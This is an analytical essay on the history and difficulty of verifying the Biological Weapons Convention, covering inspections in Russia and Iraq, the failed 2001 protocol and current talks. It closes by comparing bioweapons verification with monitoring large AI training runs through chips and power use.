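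Western teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994. The agreement set visits in batches of four, so the definition of a site affected how much the teams could see. Two of the plants, at Berdsk and Omutninsk, shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors. Russia defined each site by its legal boundaries and would open a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. Even so, the teams saw space for weapons-filling lines, safety barriers far stricter than the current work needed, and large production lines in buildings hardened against attack, which a vaccine company has little reason to build.

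The Russians chose private companies for most of their return visits in 1994. They went to two Pfizer plants, a government animal disease laboratory, and Evans Medical in Liverpool, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Pfizer, worried about its trade secrets, agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. At one Pfizer plant, in Indiana, the visitors found the remains of an American anthrax factory from the Second World War. Kelly thinks the visits probably did not harm commercial interests, but they alarmed the American drug industry, which later opposed the inspection protocol proposed for the treaty.

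The process collapsed because Russia refused to give Britain and the United States access to its military sites. In April 1994 they gave Russia confidential accounts of their own former programs, and Russia's account that October fell well short of what they expected. The rules for further visits limited each one to two days and required both sides to agree on its purpose. The talks gradually ended, and the last recorded step was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister that the United States never answered.

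By then the Western teams had visited seven Soviet or Russian sites, all officially civilian. Kelly describes Biopreparat as the periphery of the program, useful for its expertise and respectable appearance. The visits therefore produced good evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but almost none about whether the Russian military had stopped violating it.

### Managed access with and without a willing host

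Under managed access, an inspected party may shield secrets unrelated to compliance, for example by covering a control panel or removing labels. The three governments wrote managed access into their rules in May 1993. Kelly judges that it failed in Russia because it works only when the host cooperates closely. A visitor who meets a locked door must rely on the host's explanation of what is behind it, and Russian explanations had already proved false.

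Several governments also held practice inspections at their own sites in the 1990s to test whether such rules could work. Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and Canada and the Netherlands jointly inspected a large vaccine factory. Officials played the inspectors and tried to judge whether the equipment, records and staff fitted the plant's stated purpose, while the company decided what to keep from them. The organisers generally reported that companies could protect their secrets and still give inspectors a convincing picture of their work. Evans Medical had a similar experience in 1994, when, with help from government advisers, it dealt comfortably with the Russians' requests and showed that it had never done forbidden work.

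These exercises are good evidence that an honest company can admit inspectors without revealing its trade secrets. But the hosts had volunteered and had no weapons to hide, so the exercises did little to test whether inspectors would catch a cheat. A better test of detection would have been to plant signs of weapons work in some of the factories without telling the inspectors which.

### Thirty-nine tons of food for bacteria

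In April 1991 the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq had to declare all of these weapons, and UNSCOM had to check the declarations and supervise the destruction of the weapons. Inspectors could arrive unannounced, fly over the country in helicopters and an American U-2 spy plane, question staff and install cameras. An embargo on Iraq's oil would last until Iraq complied, so obstruction cost it oil revenue.

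For four years Iraq insisted it had run only a small defensive research project with ten staff at one site. Smithson recounts that Rihab Taha, who led the weapons scientists, made them sign a document in 1991 accepting execution if they revealed what they had done. Inspectors also started with poor intelligence. According to the United Nations (2005), Iraq had kept its main production plant, Al Hakam, so secret that the coalition did not recognise it as a weapons site and never bombed it.

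An inventory of germs is weak evidence, but a country that imports growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria, leaves a record with its suppliers. In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing agency bought nearly 39 tons of growth media. Iraq said its hospitals needed it to diagnose patients, but the United Nations (1995) reported that, by Iraq's own figures, they used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the order would have lasted about two centuries, though the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

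The packaging also did not fit Iraq's claim that the media was for hospitals. Hospitals buy media in packets of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened, but these drums held between 25 and 100 kilograms. The order left out the types hospitals used most and instead contained types suited to growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis. Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990 and found more large packages.

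UNSCOM found about 22 of the 39 tons of growth media in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and the paperwork after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to the Baghdad region, where there were no riots, and nobody had resupplied the looted hospitals from the remaining stock. Iraq produced delivery documents to support the story and later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

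This accounting proved that Iraq's declaration was false and suggested production on an industrial scale. UNSCOM could not determine from it which germs Iraq had grown or whether it had put them into weapons. The missing 17 tons set only a rough upper limit on what Iraq might have made from that order.

Al Hakam was the obvious place to look for the missing media. Iraq said the plant had always been meant to make animal feed, but its design included an expensive air filter for the animal house, of the kind that keeps dangerous germs from escaping. Iraq had also given a false destination for a fermenter it bought for the plant. According to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons news, one internal inspection report concluded that neither Al Hakam nor a vaccine plant at Daura could be used to make biological weapons. Its conclusion infuriated other inspectors. Iraq later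 admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam and about 5,400 litres of concentrated toxin at Daura.

In autumn 1994, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation into the 2003 war, UNSCOM reviewed all its evidence on equipment and growth media and became more suspicious of Al Hakam. In April 1995 it told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used these materials to make biological agents. Iraq badly wanted the embargo lifted, and its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, hinted that Iraq would address the biological question if an end to the embargo looked more likely. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied ever putting them into weapons. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing growth media.

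### What Hussein Kamal's defection added

General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs for years, left Baghdad for Jordan on 7 August 1995. Ten days later Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted that month, blamed Kamal for hiding information and described a much larger program. The table lists the quantities Iraq then declared, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records them.

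| Agent | Concentrated agent made (litres) | Put into munitions (litres) | Aerial bombs filled | Missile warheads filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | at least 19,000 | nearly 10,000 | 100 | 13 |
| Anthrax | 8,500 | about 6,500 | 50 | 10 |
| Aflatoxin | 2,200 | 1,580 | 16 | 2 |

Iraq had stationed biological weapons at four places in January 1991, as the Gulf War began. Aflatoxin was an odd choice of agent, because it comes from mould on grain and causes liver cancer after many years, so it would hardly stop an advancing army. Smithson adds that the warheads would probably have destroyed most of the agent or spread it badly, since their fuses went off only when the warheads hit the ground.

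On 20 August, Iraqi officials directed UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, to a farm that they said belonged to Kamal. In a locked chicken house, his team found boxes holding more than half a million pages, mostly about nuclear work. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* reports that Iraq admitted nine months later that officials had burned the rest of the collection at another farm a few days before Ekeus's visit.

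Iraq made its new disclosures five days before Ekeus interviewed Kamal on 22 August, although people often credit Kamal with revealing the program. In UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), a record of the interview, Ekeus and his colleagues supply most of the details about germ weapons and Kamal agrees. When Ekeus asks whether there were 25 warheads, Kamal says yes. His defection mattered mainly because Iraqi leaders did not know what he would say and wanted to speak first. They might have had less to confess without UNSCOM's earlier work on growth media, which had already made them admit to production. The defection then led them to admit that Iraq had filled weapons, which the media could not show.

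Kamal also told Ekeus that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons and that "nothing remained" of the biological ones. He was largely right, but UNSCOM had good reason not to rely on him. He gave conflicting answers about whether Iraq had destroyed the weapons before or after inspectors arrived. He also said that work on the nerve agent VX had ended with the Iran-Iraq war in 1988, while documents and later Iraqi admissions showed that it had continued until the end of 1990.

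In May and June 1996, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam. Teams blew up every building and set several hundred damaged pieces of equipment in concrete to prevent repair, according to the United Nations (1996). They spared air conditioners and some other ordinary items.

Smithson reports that from 1992 Al Hakam made about 40 tons a year of a bacterial pesticide, which staff dried into particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Iraqi farmers disliked the product, but making it taught Taha's group how to dry anthrax, which keeps far longer as a powder than as a liquid. The plant's chief technician said that workers could have switched the line to anthrax within a week. By April 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras at Al Hakam, which could record the dryer running but not the experience Iraq was gaining from it.

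### Why Iraq could not prove a negative

Iraq told UNSCOM that it had secretly destroyed its germ weapons in mid-1991, which appears to have been true, although the ceasefire terms required it to destroy them in front of inspectors. Iraqi officials said that the order had been oral, and none of them could remember its date. Their crews had treated the agent with chemicals, blown up the bombs and buried the pieces. Buried containers of deactivated anthrax could show that some had been destroyed, but not how much there had been.

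Iraq had also falsely claimed to have destroyed weapons in order to hide other things. It said it had destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83, which covered up its work on building its own engines. In UNSCOM (1998), a briefing for diplomats, inspectors explained that aerial photographs showed no activity at the places and times Iraq claimed to have destroyed missile launchers. Iraq then changed the date it had given. After that, inspectors had little reason to accept its word on the biological weapons.

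The report published with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) lists the remaining gaps. Investigators could not account for about 500 aerial bombs of the type that Iraq had filled with germs, because too little was left of them. Physical evidence contradicted Iraq's claim to have destroyed 15 biological warheads all at once. UNSCOM declined to draw up a balance of biological material because it did not trust the figures for how much Iraq had made or destroyed.

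Iraq argued in August 1998 that UNSCOM should either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. This resembled the presumption of innocence, but UNSCOM replied that the Security Council had given Iraq the duty to disclose, and that only Iraq controlled the records. Reversing the burden would have rewarded successful concealment. But Iraq could not hand over weapons that no longer existed or records that it had never made. Iraq still maintained in *A Factual Report about Iraq's Implementation of its obligations under para (22)* (2002) that it had given a complete account in June 1996. Destroying the weapons in secret had saved it some embarrassment in 1991, but left no outside witnesses who could confirm the destruction.

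### The mobile laboratories that did not exist

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Meanwhile, the American and British governments had to judge the program from outside. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's germ program was active and larger than before the Gulf War. They described production plants on trucks and a train that could, within days, make as much agent as Iraq had made before 1991. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile plants to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, and the United States invaded six weeks later.

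An American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), then searched the country. According to Smithson, the group found no credible evidence of mobile weapons plants and no active biological weapons program. The claim about mobile plants had come from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. Two trailers that American forces had captured were almost certainly built to make hydrogen for weather balloons. The group also found that Iraq had developed its own growth media during the 1990s to get round sanctions, and suspected that it meant to resume the weapons work one day. That possible intention was a real concern, but it was a much weaker case for war than mobile weapons plants would have been.

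Past deception helped cause the mistake. UNSCOM had not found Iraq's full program after four years of inspections with extraordinary powers, so officials could dismiss a later search that found nothing. Suppose an analyst in 2002 saw an 80% chance that Iraq had a hidden program. If inspectors would find such a program only 30% of the time, a search that found nothing should lower the estimate to about 74%. If they would find it 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 29%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the same result reassured people who trusted inspections and barely changed the minds of those who did not.

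This reasoning could justify suspicion, but not "high confidence" in trucks that only one man had described. The governments could also have given the inspectors more time. According to the United Nations (2003), earlier UN inspectors had checked reports of suspect sites with possible underground structures and found nothing that matched.

### What depended on the host

The Russian visits depended on consent, and Russia consented only where it had less to lose. Britain and the United States had no penalty they were willing to impose. The Security Council could not impose the kind of inspections it had imposed on Iraq, because Russia could veto them. Kelly doubts that any procedure devised by 2002 could have established whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons.

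Iraq's defeat gave UNSCOM the right to enter sites without notice, the backing of an embargo that penalized lying, and the authority to blow up Al Hakam. Iraq still obstructed inspections: in June 1996, while crews were finishing the demolition, it refused inspectors access to other sites, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Inspection also took a large effort, even though Iraq's program was small. Smithson estimates that Iraq's weapons staff numbered about 500, less than a hundredth of her estimate for the Soviet Union. By October 1995, UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites in Iraq, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Its operating costs for all types of weapon reached about $100 million by the end of that year, not counting the staff and equipment that governments lent it.

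The evidence about growth media depended less on Iraq's defeat, because much of it came from foreign suppliers. Other governments could have collected the sales records without entering Iraq, and some had already refused it licences for large fermenters. This method would work against any country that has to buy its equipment or materials abroad, provided the sellers cooperate. It would have been much less useful against the Soviet Union, which supplied its program mainly from its own industry. Iraq also learned to make growth media from corn and whey once it could no longer import media freely.

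## Why the treaty still has no verification system

When Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet program in 1992, members of the Biological Weapons Convention were already looking for ways to add the checks it lacked, and they still are. In four decades they have produced a voluntary yearly questionnaire, a long technical study and a 218-page draft agreement that they never adopted.

### Declarations nobody checks

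Since 1987, members have sent one another yearly declarations about their biological work, known as confidence-building measures. The declarations cover laboratories, biodefense research, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks, and laws passed to carry out the treaty.

Only 60 of the 189 members have filed every year since 2020, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a study by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Another 76 filed in some of those years, and 35 have never filed. The study attributes this mainly to overstretched officials, who have to collect facts from several ministries, and less to political resistance.

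A missing declaration is a poor sign that a country has a secret weapons program. A complete declaration doesn't prove innocence either, because the treaty gives nobody the job of checking it and a government with a secret program can submit one too. Declarations become useful when someone can compare them with other information. In Iraq, UNSCOM had the staff and authority to ask how much growth medium the country's hospitals used, and Iraq's own figures showed that its explanation for importing 39 tons was absurd.

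### What the experts concluded in 1993

In September 1991 the members asked a group of government experts to study verification from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) lists the 21 measures its delegations proposed. Analysts could apply some from a distance, for example by following scientific publications, tracking equipment sales or studying satellite images. Others required entering a site to interview staff, audit records, take samples, give workers medical examinations or leave instruments running.

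The experts judged each measure by criteria such as cost, effect on commercial secrets, and how well it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work. They agreed that no single measure could show whether a state was complying. Some measures were inherently unable to make that distinction between forbidden and permitted work.

The experts then examined five example combinations, looking for cases where measures achieved more together than the sum of their separate results. Suppose a state declares that a building makes animal vaccine. The declaration alone proves little, and so does the sight of a fermenter. But an inspector who has read the declaration can check whether the fermenter, air filters and production records fit a vaccine plant. The experts suggested declarations most often as a measure to combine with others. They also warned that combining measures could not remove some weaknesses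 and might make others worse.

The experts gave a cautious endorsement, agreeing that some of the measures "would contribute to strengthening the effectiveness" of the Convention. They admitted that it was hard to assess how feasible and effective all 21 measures were, and their summary gives no estimate of how often any combination would catch a violation, the figure that matters for deterrence. Many measures also depended on an agreed list of dangerous agents and quantities, which the experts thought would be difficult to draw up. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands did tell the group that their practice inspections had not exposed commercial secrets.

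### The draft protocol

A special conference considered the experts' findings in 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, was to consider "possible verification measures" and draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. The measures had to be reliable, cost-effective, non-discriminatory and as non-intrusive as possible. Reliability and non-intrusiveness conflict in biology, and the negotiators spent six and a half years trying to balance them.

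By 2001 the negotiators' working draft ran to 343 pages, full of square brackets around wording that at least one delegation rejected. Tóth, who was chairing again, replaced it with a shorter compromise. His text would have required members to declare certain kinds of facility, including some biodefense sites and laboratories working with listed agents. An international organisation would have made routine visits to a random sample of the declared sites, and a member that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation.

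About 55 states were taking part in the talks. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that more than 50 of these states said on 23 and 24 July 2001 that Tóth's text should be the basis for a final decision that year. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support it "even with changes".

### The American objections

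Mahley's main argument was that the protocol would not catch cheats. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), a transcript from a US government news service, gives it in detail. Chemical weapons inspectors can work from a list, because making nerve gas precursors takes a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be converted to weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, if not tens of thousands, and said the number was always changing. Members would declare an almost arbitrary selection of these sites, visitors would see a random sample of those, and most visits would be in the countries least likely to cheat.

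The arithmetic supports him on routine visits. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 200 of them, and receives ten visits a year from people who recognise weapons work half the time. If a secret program were equally likely to be at any site, the visits would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it each year. A careful government would reduce that chance further by using an undeclared site.

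But a declaration rule also helps people who already have a lead. Under the Convention as it stands, a foreign intelligence service that finds an unexplained plant must show what the plant is for. If members had to declare that kind of plant, leaving it off the list would itself be a breach, and a member could ask for an investigation without first proving intent. Mahley accepted this reasoning for chemical plants, saying that failure to declare one would be enough to raise questions. The reasoning is weaker for biology, where so many sites would lawfully be missing from the list, but the rule would have covered some of the most important Soviet sites, such as military laboratories growing anthrax.

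Mahley also claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. That was too strong. UNSCOM's information about Iraq was never complete, but it was useful enough to get Iraq to admit to large-scale production. A fairer claim is that no government would have accepted routine inspections with UNSCOM's powers.

The second argument concerned biodefense. The United States had the largest program of any country in the talks, and a full account of it could show an attacker which agents American troops were not protected against. Mahley said the draft revealed too much about biodefense work, while its exemptions still let a cheat hide. Closing those gaps with fuller declarations, he said, would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable". He acknowledged that the biodefense provisions already included several things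 Washington had demanded. The Americans were objecting to a compromise they had helped to shape, though they could reasonably reply that it neither protected their secrets nor exposed cheats.

Secrecy about biodefense also had a drawback. In September 2001, press reports revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small production plant made from commercial parts, to study the threat. The US government considered this lawful defensive research, but other treaty members had no way to judge that, and Washington would have been alarmed to discover the same work in Russia.

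The third argument was that visits could expose company secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and the layout of a production line may give the company its advantage. Mahley thought that firms would have to hide so much that visitors would become suspicious, and that rivals could exploit this by making false accusations, which a firm could answer only by revealing more.

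The governments that ran the practice inspections had reported no loss of commercial secrets, which is evidence against Mahley's fear of exposure. But nobody taking part had a motive to make false accusations. Russian visitors in the early 1990s used derelict American equipment to claim that the United States had kept a weapons capability, which suggests that Mahley had a point about false accusations.

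Some of the remaining objections had little to do with inspection. Mahley said that the text ignored conditions the Senate would insist on before ratifying it, and that other delegations treated a disarmament treaty as a trade treaty. One delegation had just demanded an end to separate export control arrangements among members of the protocol. The demand was aimed at groups such as the Australia Group, whose members coordinate restrictions on sales of equipment and germs that could help a weapons program. Some analysts believe that the talks would have failed over such demands even if the United States had stayed, so the 50 declarations of support do not prove that 50 governments were ready to sign.

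### Whether a weak system is worse than none

Mahley's claim that "no modification" would make the approach work was about biology, so other governments could not bargain over it as they could have over the ratification conditions, the biodefense declarations and the rules for protecting secrets. He said Washington had voiced this view since 1995. If so, American negotiators had spent six years helping to draft something their government thought could not succeed. The new administration of George W. Bush, which reviewed the text that spring, may also have given an old doubt more weight than its predecessor had.

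James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, gave Congress the opposite advice two weeks before the rejection. USINFO (2001) summarises his view that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that finishing it would still improve American security.

Weak inspections can do harm if governments mistake them for strong ones. If a search would probably miss a hidden program, finding nothing should barely lower suspicion, but a minister who hears "inspectors found nothing" may drop the matter. In Iraq, one UNSCOM team wrongly cleared Al Hakam, but the mistake mattered less than it might have because other inspectors kept looking.

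The Western visits to Biopreparat are a better comparison with the protocol, because Russia controlled access and could refuse it. The visitors left more suspicious than they arrived, which suggests that weak inspections need not give false reassurance if the visitors are competent and report honestly. Under those conditions, the protocol would probably have been better than nothing, as a source of leads and a legal basis for asking questions. It would not have deterred a government as determined as the Soviet one, and presenting it as a guarantee would have done the damage that Mahley feared.

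The alternative was also weak. Mahley promised that the United States would develop other ideas over the next few months. He told reporters that even without a protocol, the ban remained a "solemn obligation" for all 143 members (USINFO 2001). That was legally correct, but the Soviet Union had been under the same obligation. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reported that Washington would not endorse continuing the negotiations either, and the negotiations stopped.

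### Four years of talks about further talks

In 2022 the members agreed to put verification back on the agenda. They created a working group to meet for 60 days over four years and cover seven topics, including compliance and verification. Like the Ad Hoc Group, it works by consensus, so any delegation can block its report.

The members hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. That December, Richard Guthrie, who has written daily accounts of the treaty's meetings since 2006, noticed that one delegation was taking up a great deal of time. He could not tell whether it cared about the wording or wanted time to run out (Guthrie, 2025).

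Negotiators mark agreed paragraphs in green, but none is binding until everyone accepts the whole text. By the end of the August 2026 session, they had agreed on 93.5% of the text in formal or informal meetings. That figure overstates their progress because they had put off the subjects they disagreed on most, including whether future bodies under the treaty must also decide everything by consensus.

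On verification, the draft would have the next review conference, in 2027, set up another working group to discuss the subject. Guthrie (2026), in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, describes a clear consensus for this step. But the members still disagree about what the new group should discuss:

- The United States wanted to confine verification to Articles I and II, which cover the ban itself and the destruction of old stocks. In August it also questioned references to "legally binding" measures.
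- Several delegations reply that verification without legal force cannot work. Others would accept a mixture of binding and voluntary measures.
- Some states want verification to cover every article, including Article X, which promises the exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. That would let them challenge countries that refuse them exports.
- India wants any arrangement to apply equally to all members.
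- Russia wants the yearly declarations to cover military laboratories that a state runs abroad. It has long accused the United States of misusing such laboratories.

Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions. Guthrie (2026) reports in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* that their ministers met a week before the August session and agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including this one. Most delegations supported the overall package, so the lone American refusal of 2001 is a poor guide to who is blocking progress now. In August, a Dutch diplomat settled most of the paragraphs on the scope of verification by borrowing the wording of Article I, which everyone had accepted in 1972.

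The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates by video that the Convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He urged them to adopt the report that week. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Even with an agreement, inspections would still be a long way off, since the new group would have to negotiate them and the review conference after next is not due until 2032.

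### What an AI system could check

In September 2025, President Trump promised to lead an international effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. Software could compare scientific papers, satellite images and yearly declarations on a larger scale than any team of analysts could, and flag anomalies for people to examine. Smith and colleagues say the idea has not gone beyond exploratory discussion, and they see such tools as aids to human analysts, not as a source of verdicts.

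Much of this is a faster version of what VEREX called information monitoring. The speed would help, but it does not remove the difficulty the experts identified in 1993, because peaceful and forbidden research often look the same in the data. Suppose a system screens 10,000 laboratories, five of which are doing weapons work. If it flags 90% of those five and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, it will produce about 100 false alarms and four or five real ones. Someone would have to visit every flagged laboratory to tell them apart, and the Convention provides no one to do so.

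The treaty also has no agreed procedure for assessing, disputing or acting on what software finds. Smith and colleagues think introducing AI without one could deepen disagreement. For example, a Russian model trained on Russian data might well flag American biodefense sites.

*Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025) sets out a fuller plan for the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. Zakaria and Naik accept that nobody can verify all biological research, so they propose watching for signs of weapons work, such as unusual outbreaks or purchases of equipment, and combining these with reports that states already file to the World Health Organization and the Security Council. A designated body would place each state on a scale from full compliance to deliberate violation, and states could appeal.

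A scale is more accurate than a yes or no, and it could direct help to governments that lack the money to comply. But it also mixes capacity with intent. A poor country with no biosafety law might score badly, while a well-organised state with good laws and a hidden program could score well. The Soviet Union ran real vaccine plants and kept tidy records for visitors, so assessors using a scale would have needed Pasechnik's testimony as much as Britain did.

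### Adding checks after the signatures

Governments that wanted inspections had the most leverage before 1972, when they could have refused to sign without them. The United States took that position on chemical weapons, and the chemical treaty has inspectors. Once the biological ban was in force, a state that disliked inspections could reject them and still keep the benefits of the ban. States that wanted other things, such as easier access to biotechnology, could then ask for them in return for agreeing to verification.

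Delay also made the task harder. Biotechnology grew from a modest field into an industry with thousands of sites. The United States had expected in 1969 to keep only a very limited defensive program, but by 2001 it had a large one to protect. Diplomats also move on, and Guthrie noted in February 2026 that only a handful of people in the room had been through the briefings on scientific advice held before the 2022 conference.

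Members of a treaty can strengthen its checks after it takes effect. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an additional protocol that gives its inspectors wider access, and most countries have since accepted it. States could join one at a time, so no single government could block it, and the agency already had inspectors who could use the new powers. The Convention's members learned the truth about the Soviet program at almost the same time, but they had no inspectorate to strengthen and would have had to agree to create one.

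## How AI development compares with bioweapons as a thing to verify

Inspectors visit nuclear reactors and chemical plants all over the world, but states have never agreed to routine inspections of biology laboratories. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute much of this difference to the technologies, which they compare on two features they call distinguishability and integration.

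Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how its makers develop it, where its owners deploy it, and how fast they could convert it to the other use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, but a fermenter growing anthrax for a weapon looks the same as one growing it for a vaccine. Inspectors need closer access to tell the two uses apart when they look alike.

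Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use a technology. A visitor to a reactor learns almost nothing about the host's tanks or car industry, because nuclear technology produces little besides bombs and electricity. A visitor to a drone factory might learn a good deal about the host's armed forces and exports. Integration therefore makes it riskier to let inspectors in, which worsens the tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman found blocking so many agreements. Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" for arms control where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

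The table gives their ratings for four technologies.

| Technology | Military use easy to tell apart? | Military integration | Civilian integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | Low | Low | Limits checked by satellite, later by inspectors too |
| Nuclear material | No | Low | Low | Inspections |
| Chemicals | No | Low | High | Ban with inspections |
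| Biology since 1953 | No | Low | High | Ban without inspections |

How hard a technology is to verify can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space program used the same boosters and facilities, so Washington demanded inspections and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting their missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans dropped the demand, and the two sides agreed on limits that each could check by satellite.

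Civilian and military uses of nuclear material never became easier to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. States accepted inspections anyway because the visits revealed little beyond what inspectors came to check. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

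Chemicals and biology have identical ratings but very different treaties. Vaynman and Volpe explain that by the 1990s the chemical industry was mature and already heavily regulated at home, with few secrets left to protect, so governments could persuade it to accept inspectors. Biotechnology companies were making new discoveries and fought to protect them. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on facts outside the two ratings, and Vaynman and Volpe proposed it already knowing the outcomes. The ratings indicate which agreements will be difficult, but they cannot predict which ones governments will reach.

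### What the cases can and cannot prove

Studies of arms control often pick convenient examples. Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid this by including every technology that states have used as a weapon, or to carry one, since the industrial revolution. They found 24 and wrote case studies of 29 episodes. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and political rivalry can explain some of the failures there. For example, talks on banning anti-satellite weapons collapsed three times between 1978 and 1989, and some scholars blame the end of détente. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the same governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were stalled.

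The study left out components and production equipment, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. Both would have fallen in the dead zone, but governments had never had much reason to limit them, so counting them would have made the theory look better supported than it was. Leaving them out was fair, but it means the study has no evidence on the equipment an AI agreement would limit, and its forecast that controls on military AI will face insurmountable problems is an extrapolation.

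Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could limit what others do with AI instead of what they build, as the Geneva Protocol did for germ weapons. They concede that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That is a weak answer for people who fear a decisive military advantage or a loss of control, because there might be no time to respond.

Other comparisons use only treaties that governments signed, so they cannot show why talks fail. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), an early example written with AI in mind, reviews five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports. It concludes that verification is essential, mainly by contrasting the nuclear and chemical inspectorates with the Biological Weapons Convention. But its cases include cheating under inspection. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's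 secret nuclear work in 2002, and Syria used chemical weapons despite the chemical inspectorate.

Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026, *Trust but Quantify*) asked whether agreements on more dangerous weapons have stronger verification. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether visits happen automatically. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms, scored 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than the rest, but Miars and colleagues think politics at the time of negotiation explains the exceptions to this pattern better than danger does. The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest, since the researchers chose how much each feature counts and the Biological Weapons Convention earned almost 19 points despite having no inspectors.

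Even when a technology is easy to inspect, verification may have to wait until governments are willing to carry it out. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

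### Where a large training run falls

Daley places the computing clusters that train advanced AI between missile silos and biology as things to verify. The clusters are large industrial installations, like silos, but the same equipment can do both permitted and forbidden work, as with fermenters.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a secret training run of 10^27 FLOP, finished within two years, would need about 20,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They would draw 32 megawatts around the clock, as much as 26,000 American homes use, and with their cooling equipment would fill at least 5,000 square metres. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much power, and all are in well-documented industries such as steel and oil refining.

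The table compares such a run with a biological weapons program on the features that matter most to an inspector.

| Feature | Biological weapons program | Large AI training run | Easier to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical footprint | Ordinary-looking laboratories and factories | A large building with heavy cooling | AI |
| Supply of key equipment | Many makers, and some states build their own | A handful of firms make advanced chips | AI |
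| Power use | Similar to other factories | About 32 megawatts, day and night | AI |
| Number of actors | Thousands of relevant sites in the United States alone | 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide (2023 estimate) | AI |
| Ease of copying the product | A vial can be regrown, but a weapon needs production and delivery | A file that anyone can copy exactly | Bioweapons |
| Speed from violation to advantage | Years, often with no clear gain | Possibly months | Bioweapons |
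| Usefulness to the violator | Doubtful | High, for both armies and companies | Bioweapons |

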